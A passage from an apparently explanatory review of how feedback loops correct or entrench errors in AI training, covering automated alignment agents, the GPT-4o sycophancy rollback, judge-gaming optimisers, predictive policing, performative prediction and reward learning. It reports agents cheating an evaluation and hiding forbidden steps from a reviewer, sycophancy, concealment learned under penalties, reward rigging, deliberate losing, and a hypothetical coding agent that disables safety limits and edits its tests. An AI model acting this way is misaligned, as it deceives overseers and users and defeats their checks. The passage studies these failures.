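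Chen and colleagues also compared the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each to propose a method. The agents' best methods scored higher on all seven failures for which the researchers submitted ideas. But the researchers could not test and revise their proposals, while the agents kept the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. The comparison is therefore better evidence that repeated feedback helps than that the agents are better researchers.

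Agents also sometimes tried to cheat the evaluation. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score through random variation. In others, it imitated the format of a benchmark or tried to hide a forbidden step from the reviewer. None of the cheating attempts became a reported method, but the monitor could have missed better-hidden cheating.

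In another test, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, they had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. Here the agents optimised the simulated conversations directly, so these conversations no longer provided an independent test.

In all of these successes, somebody had already noticed the failure, defined it and found a way to measure it. An agent told to improve the health-care tool's cost forecasts, for example, would have had no reason to look for label bias. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that without benchmarks for unknown or rare failures, their agents have nothing to optimise.

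*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) explains why this limit could be dangerous. If automated researchers find no solution, people at least know it. But when the work is hard to supervise, the research may look convincing and still contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice, and people may then trust an unsafe system. Such errors are least likely when the researchers work on well-measured failures, so success there is weak evidence of how they would do on the rest of the problem.

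The table compares what each loop achieved with what it left uncorrected.

| Study | Feedback used | Improvement | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf and colleagues | New comparisons by a simulated judge in each of four rounds | Smaller gap between proxy and true reward; no collapse at high KL after restarting from the base policy | Some overoptimisation under every design |
| Baldo and colleagues | Penalties for habits found during training | Final counselling score of 3.80 instead of 3.37 | Some decline from the peak; a retrained reward model was exploited in new ways |
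| Nie and colleagues | Annotators' rankings and user behaviour over 15 versions | Seven of eight versions deployed after launch increased engagement | One version overfitted; effects on well-being not measured |
| Rodrigues and colleagues | Exact measurements before each claim of completion | Success up from 64.1% to 77.6%; silent failures down from 22 to 5 of 156 | 5 silent failures and 30 attempts without a claim |
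| Chen and colleagues | Scores on three to five benchmarks per failure | 26–96% of the gap closed | 4–74% of the gap, and any failure without a benchmark |

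## When does feedback preserve or worsen the error?

Revision worked best in these experiments when the feedback was more accurate than the criterion, as with exact measurements of a metal part. Other feedback can leave an error in place, hide it or make it worse, sometimes while every metric people monitor improves.

### User ratings and GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. A few days later, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* announced that the company had withdrawn the update, which it said had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in more detail how this happened.

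OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

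A modest change in the weight given to user ratings could change which answer training favours. Suppose, for illustration, that the main signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the candid answer scores 0.8 − 0.3w and the flattering one 0.6 + 0.3w. Training favours the candid answer at w = 0.3 and the flattering one at w = 0.4.

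The checks before release had much the same weakness. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Such tests measure thumbs ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, so they would also favour the flattering answer. The model also generally did well on OpenAI's fixed sets of test questions, but none of the launch tests tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

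After two days of wider use, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday 28 April. Feedback therefore corrected the error, but only after the release. A milder shift towards flattery might have taken much longer to notice.

OpenAI then changed its launch process. It said problems with personality, deception or reliability could now block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, offer users an optional early trial, and give more weight to hands-on testing and long-term satisfaction.

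Letting testers' judgement block a launch is probably the most useful of these changes, because that judgement doesn't come from user ratings. But testers can raise false alarms, and OpenAI does not report how often they felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. A test for sycophancy will not find the next unexpected fault. Some users may also stay satisfied for months with a model that always agrees with them. The explanation is also OpenAI's own early assessment. OpenAI would have to train the same update without the rating signal to find out how much that signal contributed.

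### When people correct only the failures they see

Feedback can also be accurate but incomplete. Suppose 10% of a system's outputs fail visibly and another 2% fail silently. Users report the visible failures, and developers remove 90% of them.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Visible failures (the measured rate) | 10% | 1% |
| Silent failures | 2% | 2% |
| All failures (the true rate) | 12% | 3% |
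| Silent failures as a share of all failures | 17% | 67% |

The true failure rate has fallen by three-quarters, which is a large improvement. But the measured rate has fallen by nine-tenths, and it now omits two of every three failures instead of one in six. Anyone who uses the measured rate to decide how closely to supervise the system will reduce supervision too much.

This calculation assumes that every removed failure becomes a success. But experiments with language models have found that penalising detected misconduct can teach a model to conceal it. If a fraction c of the removed failures become silent instead, the measured rate is still 1%, but the true rate is (3 + 9c)%. This is 6% if c is one-third, and 12%, the same as at the start, if c is 1.

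The correction can then do more harm than good. Suppose a visible failure does 1 unit of harm and a silent one does k units, because people discover it later. Per 100 outputs, removing 9 visible failures prevents 9 units of harm, and the 9c new silent failures add 9ck units. Total harm therefore rises if k is greater than 1/c, which is 3 when c is one-third. An unpaid refund that a customer discovers after a month could easily do more than three times the harm of a visible failure.

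The remedy is to audit a random sample of unreported outputs. In the example without concealment, silent failures make up 2.2% of these outputs before the correction (2 of every 90) and 2.0% afterwards (2 of every 99). An auditor who recognised the failures would find that their rate had barely changed while reports fell tenfold, which would show that the feedback was missing them.

If developers train the system on an auditor's findings, the failures that remain will tend to be those the auditor can't recognise. Developers can avoid this by keeping one check purely for measurement, but then they have to leave some known failures out of the training data.

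### A wrong label in an automatic search

Many developers now let one language model rewrite another's instructions, test each version, and keep whichever scores best. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on several months of running such systems, mostly to review contracts.

In one case, an agent looked for contract clauses that broke the rules, and an LLM judge compared its answers with labels based on human reviewers' decisions. A program produced the labels by searching each reviewer's record for a particular piece of text. When the text was missing, it marked the clause as compliant, even if the reviewer's comment described a violation.

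One agreement lacked tax clauses required in its jurisdiction, but the program had labelled it compliant. The agent correctly pointed out the omission, and the judge, following the label, counted this as a false alarm. The optimiser then treated the correct answer as an error and deleted the tax-compliance rules from the agent's instructions. The score went up even though the agent got worse at its job. In a one-off evaluation, the wrong label would have affected the agent's score on only one case. Here, the agent also lost rules it needed for other contracts.

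Wahi saw similar results when the fault was in another part of the system. In an early prototype that tuned a judge of code quality, the optimiser replaced the judge's scoring guide with a placeholder. The software could no longer read the judge's output, so it gave every program a default score of 3 out of 5. These scores happened to be closer to the reference scores than the judge's own (an average error of 0.92 instead of 0.96), so the system selected the placeholder as the best guide. In another case, the optimiser filled an agent's explanations with keywords that the judge scored highly. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in finding defects did not improve.

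An unreliable judge doesn't always do this much damage. Suppose a judge accepts right answers with probability TPR and wrong ones with probability FPR. A common training method compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same question. If a fraction p of the answers are wrong, this average is (1 − p)TPR + pFPR, so a right answer beats it by pJ on average, where

J = TPR − FPR.

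According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), wrong answers die out during training if J is positive and take over if it is negative. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on judges' errors, likewise finds that these errors only scale the learning signal by J, as long as they depend only on whether the answer is right. For example, a judge that misjudges 30% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones has J = 0.4, so the signal is weaker but training still favors right answers.

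*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) added errors to the verdicts used to train a model on programming tasks. The best test score was 0.892 with 5% errors in each direction, 0.869 with 30%, and 0.781 with 50%, when the verdicts carried no information. Raising the error rate from 5% to 30% therefore lost only about a fifth of the gain over uninformative verdicts. The experiment used a single random seed and reported peak scores, so small differences mean little.

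The tax label did so much harm because the error wasn't random. Suppose 5% of contracts, all of the same type, have reversed labels and the rest are labelled correctly. Over all contracts, J is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, which looks excellent. For contracts of that type, J is −1, and training on them teaches the opposite of what people want. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found a milder version of this with real test suites for programs. The weak tests did not amplify wrong programs on average, but close to half of the undeserved reward went to real bugs, concentrated on tasks that could be predicted in advance. An average error rate is therefore a poor guide to whether a judge is safe to optimise against.

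Wahi recommends that fixed rules should overrule language-model judges. His system limits how much the optimiser may change at once, checks that the new instructions still work, and hides some test cases from the optimiser. It also includes impossible cases, like those in ImpossibleBench, to expose cheating. In about fifty rounds, these rules blocked or reversed 13 changes. Six of the 13 lowered the measured score after a language-model grader had approved them.

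These checks would probably not catch a reversed label, though, because the repeated tests and the hidden cases use labels from the same faulty program. An appeal would be a better safeguard here. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes a system in which a simple checker scores every answer and a small language model rechecks those the checker rejects. The system uses these rechecks to estimate how often the checker wrongly rejects answers, and adjusts the training to compensate. Someone who reread the rejected tax finding alongside the reviewer's comment could have found the mistake. But appeals against rejections don't correct wrongly accepted answers, and adjusting for an average error rate doesn't fix errors concentrated in one type of case.

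Developers can also try to improve the judge. Wahi changed his code-quality judge's instructions in four successive rounds without lasting gain. When he then required it to give its reasons before its score, it exactly matched the reference scores on 28 of 54 code directories, up from 25 at the start. Three extra matches could easily be luck, though he considers the result important, and a model had produced 39 of the 54 reference scores. His report is one engineer's account of private systems, mostly with fewer than 20 test cases each. It is good evidence that such failures can happen, but not of how common they are.

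### Police records and patrols

Even if every label is correct, feedback can mislead when the system's decisions determine which cases people see. For example, an employer learns how well someone works only after hiring them, so hiring software gets no feedback on the people it rejects. Predictive policing software has the same problem because it uses past incidents to decide where to send officers, who then record new incidents in the places they visit.

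*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models predictive policing with an urn of balls in two colours, one for each of two neighbourhoods, A and B. Every day the police draw a ball, send their only officer to the matching neighbourhood and put the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, the police add another ball of the same colour. The goal is for each neighbourhood's share of patrols to match its share of crime.

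Suppose A and B have equal crime rates, but the urn starts with 75 balls for A and 25 for B because of past policing. The long-run share of patrols sent to A is a random draw from a beta distribution with a mean of 75%. More data do not correct the initial imbalance, because the police collect most of the new data in A.

Suppose instead that a visit to A uncovers a crime 10% of the time and a visit to B 11% of the time. B should get about 52% of the patrols, but Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run it gets all of them. B gets more patrols because its crime rate is higher, and the extra patrols then record still more crime there.

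This result gives only the direction of the drift, which can be very slow. If we ignore chance, the number of balls for A grows in proportion to the number for B raised to the power 10/11. If the urn starts with 100 balls of each colour, B's share reaches about 59% after 10,000 recorded crimes and 90% only after more than three trillion. When crime rates are this similar, a biased starting point is likely to matter more in practice than the runaway effect.

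The drift is much faster when the differences are larger and the memory is shorter. Ensign and colleagues used data from Oakland, California, where police had recorded 609 incidents in one area and only 7 in another. Estimates of drug use suggested a much smaller difference, 3.69 incidents a day against 2.36, so the busier area should have received 61% of the patrols. In simulations that gave old records less and less weight, the busier area ended up with all of the patrols.

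Reports from residents reduce the problem because they don't depend on where officers go. If the urn gives them the same weight as incidents officers discover, the busier area's share is about 66% under the paper's formula. This assumes that residents of both areas report crimes at the true rate.

Ensign and colleagues propose correcting the loop by discarding records in proportion to how often officers visit a place. If officers spend 90% of their days in A and 10% in B, the police keep 10% of the incidents discovered in A and 90% of those discovered in B. With an equal crime rate λ, each area then contributes 0.9 × 0.1 × λ = 0.09λ records a day, so the areas look alike in the data. Giving each record a weight that falls as patrols increase has the same effect. In simulations of PredPol, a commercial policing program, this filtering kept patrols fluctuating around the correct share without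 any change to the program.

The correction discards a lot of data (82% in this example) and cannot supply data about places that officers never visit. It also assumes that officers discover crime at the true rate wherever they go. If they search more people in A than in B, their records will overstate crime in A even after the correction. Ensign and colleagues, who tested their solution only in simulations, acknowledge that crime reporting is skewed and that this might make the solution fail.

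### Forecasts that change the outcome

In the urn model, patrols affect which crimes the police record but not how many crimes people commit. Some forecasts also change the outcome. If a bank considers a borrower risky, it charges more interest, which makes the borrower more likely to default. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such forecasts performative. Developers usually respond to the changing data by retraining the model on the latest outcomes, and the paper works out when repeated retraining converges.

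Let θ be the model's parameters and D(θ) the distribution of data that results when people act on its forecasts. Each retraining chooses the parameters with the lowest expected loss (a measure of forecasting error) on the data that resulted from the previous model's forecasts. Three numbers determine whether the process converges.

- ε limits how strongly the data respond to the model. Changing the parameters by a distance d shifts the data by at most εd.
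- γ is the minimum curvature of the loss. A high value means that the loss rises quickly as the parameters move away from the best ones.
- β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes when the parameters or the data change.

Retraining two different models brings them closer together if εβ/γ is below 1. If

ε < γ/β,

then repeated retraining converges to a single *stable point*, a model that retraining no longer changes. After t rounds, the remaining distance is at most (εβ/γ)^t times the initial distance. If εβ/γ = 0.5, for example, ten rounds remove at least 99.9% of it.

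Convergence is not guaranteed if any of these conditions fails, as the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out. For example, if a traffic forecast that every driver follows predicts a jam, drivers avoid the road and it stays clear. The retrained model then predicts a clear road, which causes a jam, and the forecasts alternate forever.

Convergence doesn't guarantee the best available model. A *stable* model has the lowest loss on the data its own use produces, while an *optimal* model has the lowest loss when each model is judged on the data it would produce. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and the same calculation works for loans.

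Suppose a bank forecasts default rates for two equally large groups of borrowers. If it forecast 50% for both, 70% of the riskier group and 30% of the safer group would default. Each percentage point that a group's forecast moves away from 50% moves its actual default rate 0.2 points in the same direction. The bank first forecasts 70% for the riskier group, and 74% default. It retrains its model and forecasts 74%, and 74.8% default. With further retraining, the forecast approaches 75%, which is also the default rate it would produce.

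| Model | Forecast for the riskier group | Actual default rate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

The optimal model exaggerates the risk but has a smaller squared error, because it pushes the two groups further apart and so makes defaults easier to predict. It is optimal only by the bank's success criterion, and the bank presumably didn't want to cause more defaults among its riskier borrowers.

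When forecasts have little effect on the data, stable and optimal models are close together. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between them is at most 2Lε/γ, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which the effect, measured by ε, is stronger and lies between γ/2β and γ/β. Retraining still converges, but to the model with the highest loss of all when each model's effect on the data is counted. A bank therefore can't assume that its model is good just because retraining no longer changes it.

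If retraining doesn't converge, adding a penalty for large parameters can make it settle on a stable model, but that model may not be optimal. To find an optimal one, the bank would need to know how borrowers respond to its forecasts, which it could perhaps learn by varying interest rates at random. This is expensive and hard to justify to the borrowers who pay more. Even then, the optimal model can be hard to find because the loss may have several local minima. A bank that wants fewer defaults also has to include that aim in its criterion.

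### Agents that can influence what they learn

The bank's model affects borrowers, but its training doesn't reward it for making later retraining easier. The problem is harder if an agent maximises its reward while still learning what the reward should be. It may then gain by steering the learning towards a reward that is easy to obtain. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child accepts the first answer as final, and the reward is 10 for being a banker and 1 for being a doctor.

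A learning process is *riggable* if the agent's choice of policy can change the reward function it should expect to learn, and *unriggable* otherwise. This expected reward function is the average of the possible reward functions, weighted by how likely the agent is to learn each one.

A process is *influenceable* if facts about the environment do not by themselves determine which reward function is right. In an uninfluenceable process, the agent's actions can affect how soon those facts are revealed, but not which reward function is right. Every riggable process is therefore influenceable, but some influenceable processes are not riggable.

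| What the parents would answer | Riggable | Influenceable | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same career, equally likely to be either | No | No | Asking either parent reveals the same fact |
| Each equally likely to name either career, independently | No | Yes | The odds are the same, but if the parents disagree, the career depends on whom the child asks |
| "Banker" from the mother, "doctor" from the father | Yes | Yes | The child picks a career by picking a parent |

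An unriggable process can still lead an agent to do the opposite of what was intended. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black at chess, and the agent is supposed to win with that side. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. The swap doesn't change the expected reward function, because each goal still has a probability of one-half. But losing at chess is easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap and then loses on purpose.

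Armstrong and colleagues tested the career example on a small grid, where an agent could walk to either parent, to money (for a banker) or to a stethoscope (for a doctor). Each step reduced the agent's reward by 0.1. They compared a standard agent, which learned from whichever parent it asked first, with one whose correct career was always the one its mother would name. The table shows each agent's reward for each answer the mother could give.

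| What the parents would answer | What the standard agent does | Standard agent | Comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Banker" from the mother, "doctor" from the father | Visits the mother for an answer it can already predict, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| "Doctor" from both | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent and unknown | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

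When both parents would answer "doctor", the standard agent avoids asking. An answer would make the money worthless to it, but until it asks, it counts each career as equally likely to be right and values the money at half of 10. When the mother would answer "banker", the agent wastes steps visiting her, although going straight to the money would be better for either career. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process can lead to this kind of certain loss under a suitable relabelling of its reward functions.

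These agents had only 36 possible states, and their training rewarded them for how their actions affected what they learned. In ordinary RLHF, by contrast, the reward model stays fixed while the policy trains. Even if developers later replace the reward model, the policy earns no reward in the current round for influencing the replacement. The concern is greater for agents that work for long periods while people keep revising the agents' goals.

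The proposed remedy is to make the reward depend on what would have happened if the agent had behaved in some default way. Suppose people tell an agent to maximise whatever reward they will write in an envelope in an hour. The agent can write a high reward itself. If they instead tell the comparison agent to maximise the reward they would have written had they never switched it on, it gains nothing by tampering with the envelope.

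This requires the agent to work out what would have happened without it, which probably gets harder the longer it has been running. The designers must also choose the default behaviour and define terms such as "asking" and "parent" precisely. In the experiment, the mother's answer counted as correct only because the default was to visit her. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process which people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. But people can repair the criterion only if they can modify it, and a learning rule that nobody can change would preserve any mistake its designers made. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for a compromise that is "almost unriggable" but still modifiable, and leave this to future work.

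## How far does the first specification limit what feedback can recover?

Even if people saw every output, judged it correctly and never tired of rating, their feedback would correct only some errors in the first criterion, however many ratings they gave. Whether an error can be corrected depends on whether the criterion can express the intended objective, and on whether people would give different feedback if they wanted something else.

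### Wrong weights on the right attributes

Let the designers of a news app want

U = x₁ − 2x₂,

where x₁ is the time readers spend on an article and x₂ is how badly it misleads them. Their criterion has the form w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ but starts with the wrong weights, say 1 and −0.5.

If ratings are exact, two of them can correct the weights. An article with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 gets a rating of 1, so w₁ must be 1. Another with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1 gets −1, so w₂ must be −2. If ratings are noisy, more are needed. The standard error of w₂ is about σ/(s√n), where σ is the noise in a rating, n is the number of ratings, and s is how much x₂ varies among articles with the same x₁. If σ and s are both 1, the standard error after 100 ratings is about 0.1. With enough ratings, the starting weights make no difference unless the designers have ruled out the true ones, for instance by not allowing w₂ to fall below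 −1.

Feedback works less well when the attributes rise and fall together. At s = 0.1, the same precision takes 10,000 ratings. If x₂ is always exactly 0.3x₁, no number of ratings is enough, because all weights with w₁ + 0.3w₂ = 0.4 fit equally well. These include the true weights, 1 and −2, but also the weights 0.1 and 1, which reward misleading articles. The designers then need ratings of unusual articles, such as long ones that are scrupulously honest.

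### A missing attribute

Now suppose the criterion omits x₂ and can only be w₁x₁. In the existing articles, x₂ rises by 0.3 on average for every unit of x₁, so utility rises by 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4. With enough ratings, the fitted weight settles at 0.4, which predicts the ratings of existing articles at least as well as any other weight.

The app then optimises for reading time, and the easiest way to increase it is to write misleading headlines. If x₂ now rises by 0.8 per unit of x₁, the true slope is 1 − 2 × 0.8 = −0.6. An article with x₁ = 10 scores 4 but has a true value of −6.

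Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that, under certain conditions, a Bayesian learner's beliefs end up within a set that depends on the candidates and on the actual distribution of the data. If the truth is among the candidates, this set contains only the true value. Otherwise it may contain several values, and the beliefs need not settle on any fixed distribution over them. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, showed that beliefs concentrate near the candidates with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. For ratings with bell-curve noise of fixed size, the closest candidate is the least-squares fit, which is 0.4 here and changes when the data change.

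Refitting on the new articles changes the weight to −0.6. The app then cuts reading time. If the misleading headlines disappear, the next refit brings the weight back to 0.4 and the cycle starts again. None of these weights represents a preference for long, honest articles.

Economists study similar loops. *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (2025) describes people who learn from data but rule out the process that generates it. In a *Berk–Nash equilibrium*, an agent's actions are best given its beliefs, and its beliefs are the best available fit to the data those actions produce. According to *Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning* (2024), learning converges to such an equilibrium under moderate conditions. But *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014) includes an example with no such equilibrium, in which an agent has two actions and two wrong theories about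 them. Whenever the agent uses the first action, the results fit the theory that favours the second, but when it uses only the second, the theory that favours the first fits better.

In an experiment in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), people showed a robot how to keep away from a user's body. When the robot could measure its distance from a laptop but not from the person, it inferred that it should avoid the laptop. More demonstrations that fitted this explanation made it more certain.

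A poor fit sometimes reveals that an attribute is missing. If x₂ scatters around 0.3x₁ with a standard deviation of 0.2, ratings will scatter around 0.4x₁ with a standard deviation of 0.4. If raters who score the same article twice differ by only about 0.1, noise in the ratings cannot explain the rest. This evidence gets weaker the more closely a known attribute follows the missing one, and someone still has to work out what the missing attribute is.

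Neural reward models partly avoid the problem because they read the whole answer and learn their own features. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that earlier theory mostly assumed fixed features and so left this learning out. A network can learn to recognise misleading headlines if its data contain enough of them with low ratings. It can't learn about events that are absent from its input and that the raters can't see, and it is unlikely to learn a feature that hardly affects the ratings in its data.

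### Low error without low regret

A system's *regret* is the difference between the best true value it could have achieved and the true value it achieves. A reward model can be almost perfectly accurate on average and still cause a lot of regret, because developers measure its error on outputs from the system before it is trained on the reward model, while regret depends on the system's outputs after that training.

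Suppose ordinary answers are worth 0.5 and the reward model scores them correctly. One answer in a million is worth 0, but the reward model scores it 1, so its average error on the original data is one millionth. Developers then train the system against this fixed reward model with a KL penalty of strength β, as in Gans's example. At β = 0.1, the worthless answer makes up 0.015% of outputs. At β = 0.05 it makes up 2.2%, and at β = 0.03 it makes up about 95%, for a regret of 0.47.

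In general, if the average error on the old outputs is ε, the average error on the new ones is at most Wε, where W is the largest factor by which training has raised any output's probability. In the last case W is about 945,000, so the bound is almost useless.

More data from the old system may not help. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) attributes overoptimisation to this shift in outputs, as Fluri and colleagues did earlier. With unlimited comparisons, a reward model converges to the best approximation of human preferences on the starting policy's answers, but another approximation is usually better once training changes the policy. RLHF may therefore miss the best policy even with unlimited comparisons and training.

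This result concerns reward models that cannot represent human preferences exactly, which Ackermann and colleagues consider the usual case. A reward model that could represent them exactly would eventually learn the right score for every answer, because a language model gives every answer some probability. But learning the right score for a one-in-a-million answer could take a very long time.

Such failures also happen in practice. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes an experiment in which researchers froze a fully trained reward model for Atari games and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The agent's score under the reward model rose while its actual game score fell sharply.

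Ackermann and colleagues propose a partial fix that needs no new labels. They retrain the reward model on the old comparisons but count answers more heavily if the current policy is more likely to produce them. In the news app, suppose 5% of the rated articles are clickbait, where x₂ rises by 0.8 per unit of x₁, and the rest are ordinary articles, where it rises by 0.3. If reading times are similar in both groups, the fitted weight is 0.35. Once the app produces 90% clickbait, the best weight is −0.5. The old ratings yield this weight if the influence of each clickbait rating is multiplied by 0.9/0.05 = 18 and that of each ordinary rating by 0.1/0.95 ≈ 0.11.

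Reweighting makes the estimate noisier, so it is only about as precise as one based on 6% as many ratings. The noise is worse for comparisons, because the weights of the two answers multiply. Ackermann and colleagues' bound on the estimation error grows in proportion to the largest weight. If none of the rated articles were clickbait, there are no clickbait ratings to reweight.

The method did better than standard RLHF in tests on summarisation and chatbot tasks, although the researchers retrained only at intervals because retraining after every update would have been impractical. They don't claim it will always find the best policy. Even with its new weight of −0.5, the news app's reward still has no term for x₂, so it only discourages articles that people spend time on. Even a better reward model may not fix a policy that has already overoptimised, as the experiments with repeated RLHF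 showed.

### Different objectives that fit the same feedback

Feedback may fail to identify the true objective even when the criterion can express it, because other objectives would lead to exactly the same feedback. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which reward functions various kinds of feedback cannot distinguish, even with unlimited data.

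Let R be the true reward function, f(R) the feedback it produces, and g(R) what developers want to compute from R, such as the best policy. Learning may end at any reward function R′ with f(R′) = f(R). This does no harm if every such R′ also satisfies g(R′) = g(R).

Some ambiguity in the reward is harmless. For example, we can assign any number Φ(s) to each state s and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount on future rewards, without changing the best policy. Over a whole run, these additions cancel except for a constant that depends on the starting state. An agent gains nothing by lingering in a state with a high Φ, because it loses a little of the bonus at each step it stays and the rest when it leaves.

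Rankings leave a more serious ambiguity. Suppose three outcomes are worth 0, 3 and 5 in one case and 0, 2 and 5 in another. A rater who never makes mistakes ranks them the same way in both cases. But an agent choosing between the middle outcome and a coin toss between the other two, which is worth 2.5 on average, should take the middle outcome in the first case and the coin toss in the second.

Raters who make mistakes can provide more information here. Under the usual choice formula, they prefer the best outcome to the middle one 88% of the time in the first case and 95% in the second, so how often they err reveals the distances. Skalse and colleagues warn that this inference depends heavily on the exact form of the mistakes. If raters err because they are in a hurry, the inferred distances could be wrong.

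The most serious ambiguity appears when the environment changes. Suppose a delivery robot's shortcut is clear half the time and blocked half the time. Taking it is worth 4 when it is clear and 0 when it is blocked, for an average of 2. A learned reward of −96 when the shortcut is clear and 100 when it is blocked has the same average, so an expert would behave the same way under either reward. In a new building where the shortcut is clear 90% of the time, the true average is 3.6 and the learned one is −76.4.

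Skalse and colleagues prove that in this way the learned reward can be anything for actions whose results differ between the two environments. This is a worst case and requires rewards that depend on where an action leads. Most learners would arrive at simpler numbers than −96 and 100, but that protection comes from their bias toward simple rewards, not from the feedback.

Asking people to compare clear and blocked corridors directly would settle this case. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two kinds of feedback reduces the ambiguity whenever neither contains all the information in the other. But they also find that most kinds leave similar ambiguities within a single environment, so feedback from several environments is probably more useful than several kinds of feedback from one.

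### Separating what people want from how they err

All these results assume that the learner knows how people's choices depend on their objectives. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns R into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour π = p(R).

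Suppose Alice eats dessert every evening and says each morning that she wishes she hadn't. She may want to be healthy but have a weak will, or she may want dessert and only say the expected thing in the morning. She may even hate dessert and be so irrational that she always does the opposite of what she wants. For any reward function, some planner turns it into exactly Alice's behaviour. Watching her longer doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume the observer knows what she would do in every situation.

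When explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces an explanation, and show that preferring simplicity doesn't solve the problem. If a planner p and a reward function R explain the behaviour, so do the opposite planner and the reward function −R, and the program for the second pair needs only two extra minus signs. Three empty explanations are also close to the shortest possible.

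| Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|
| Zero for everything | Produces Alice's behaviour whatever she wants |
| 1 for whatever Alice does, 0 otherwise | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| −1 for whatever Alice does, 0 otherwise | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

A sensible explanation of Alice is probably longer, because it has to specify her biases in detail. Armstrong and Mindermann support this claim with qualitative arguments instead of a proof. They mention that irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a full account of human bias would have to include that difference. Their results about simplicity also assume a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest.

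A learner therefore needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*, assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. People seem to share many of them, since they often agree about each other's wishes and errors. RLHF reward models also rely on one, that people usually choose the answer they value more. Under this assumption, a user who prefers a flattering answer does so because of their values and not a weakness for flattery. Developers cannot find out whether that is right by collecting more thumbs-up ratings. They could instead assume that a user's judgement counts for more after the user has checked the facts, but this is also a normative assumption.

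Imperfect assumptions can still be useful. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes two ways to improve models of human behaviour, by adding known biases by hand or by learning the model from data, and investigates how much error a method can tolerate. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) continues this work and concludes that nobody can realistically eliminate ambiguity or modelling errors, except possibly in very narrow domains.

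### How much information a safe criterion needs

The errors discussed so far involve particular attributes or kinds of feedback. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines how much a designer would have to specify in total before a highly capable agent could safely maximise the resulting criterion. It considers criteria that score only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. The designer sets the criterion r̂ once, without knowing the environment. The agent then learns how the environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected r̂.

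One example is a coding agent that runs the software for an energy grid. The agent is judged on how many outages occur and whether the code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the sensor limits that trigger them and then changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designer could forbid both tricks after seeing them, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

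True reward r\* lies between −1 and 1. To stay above a safety threshold T on average, the criterion must satisfy

I(r\*; r̂) ≥ D/p, where

D = T log₂(T/b) + (1 − T) log₂((1 − T)/(1 − b)).

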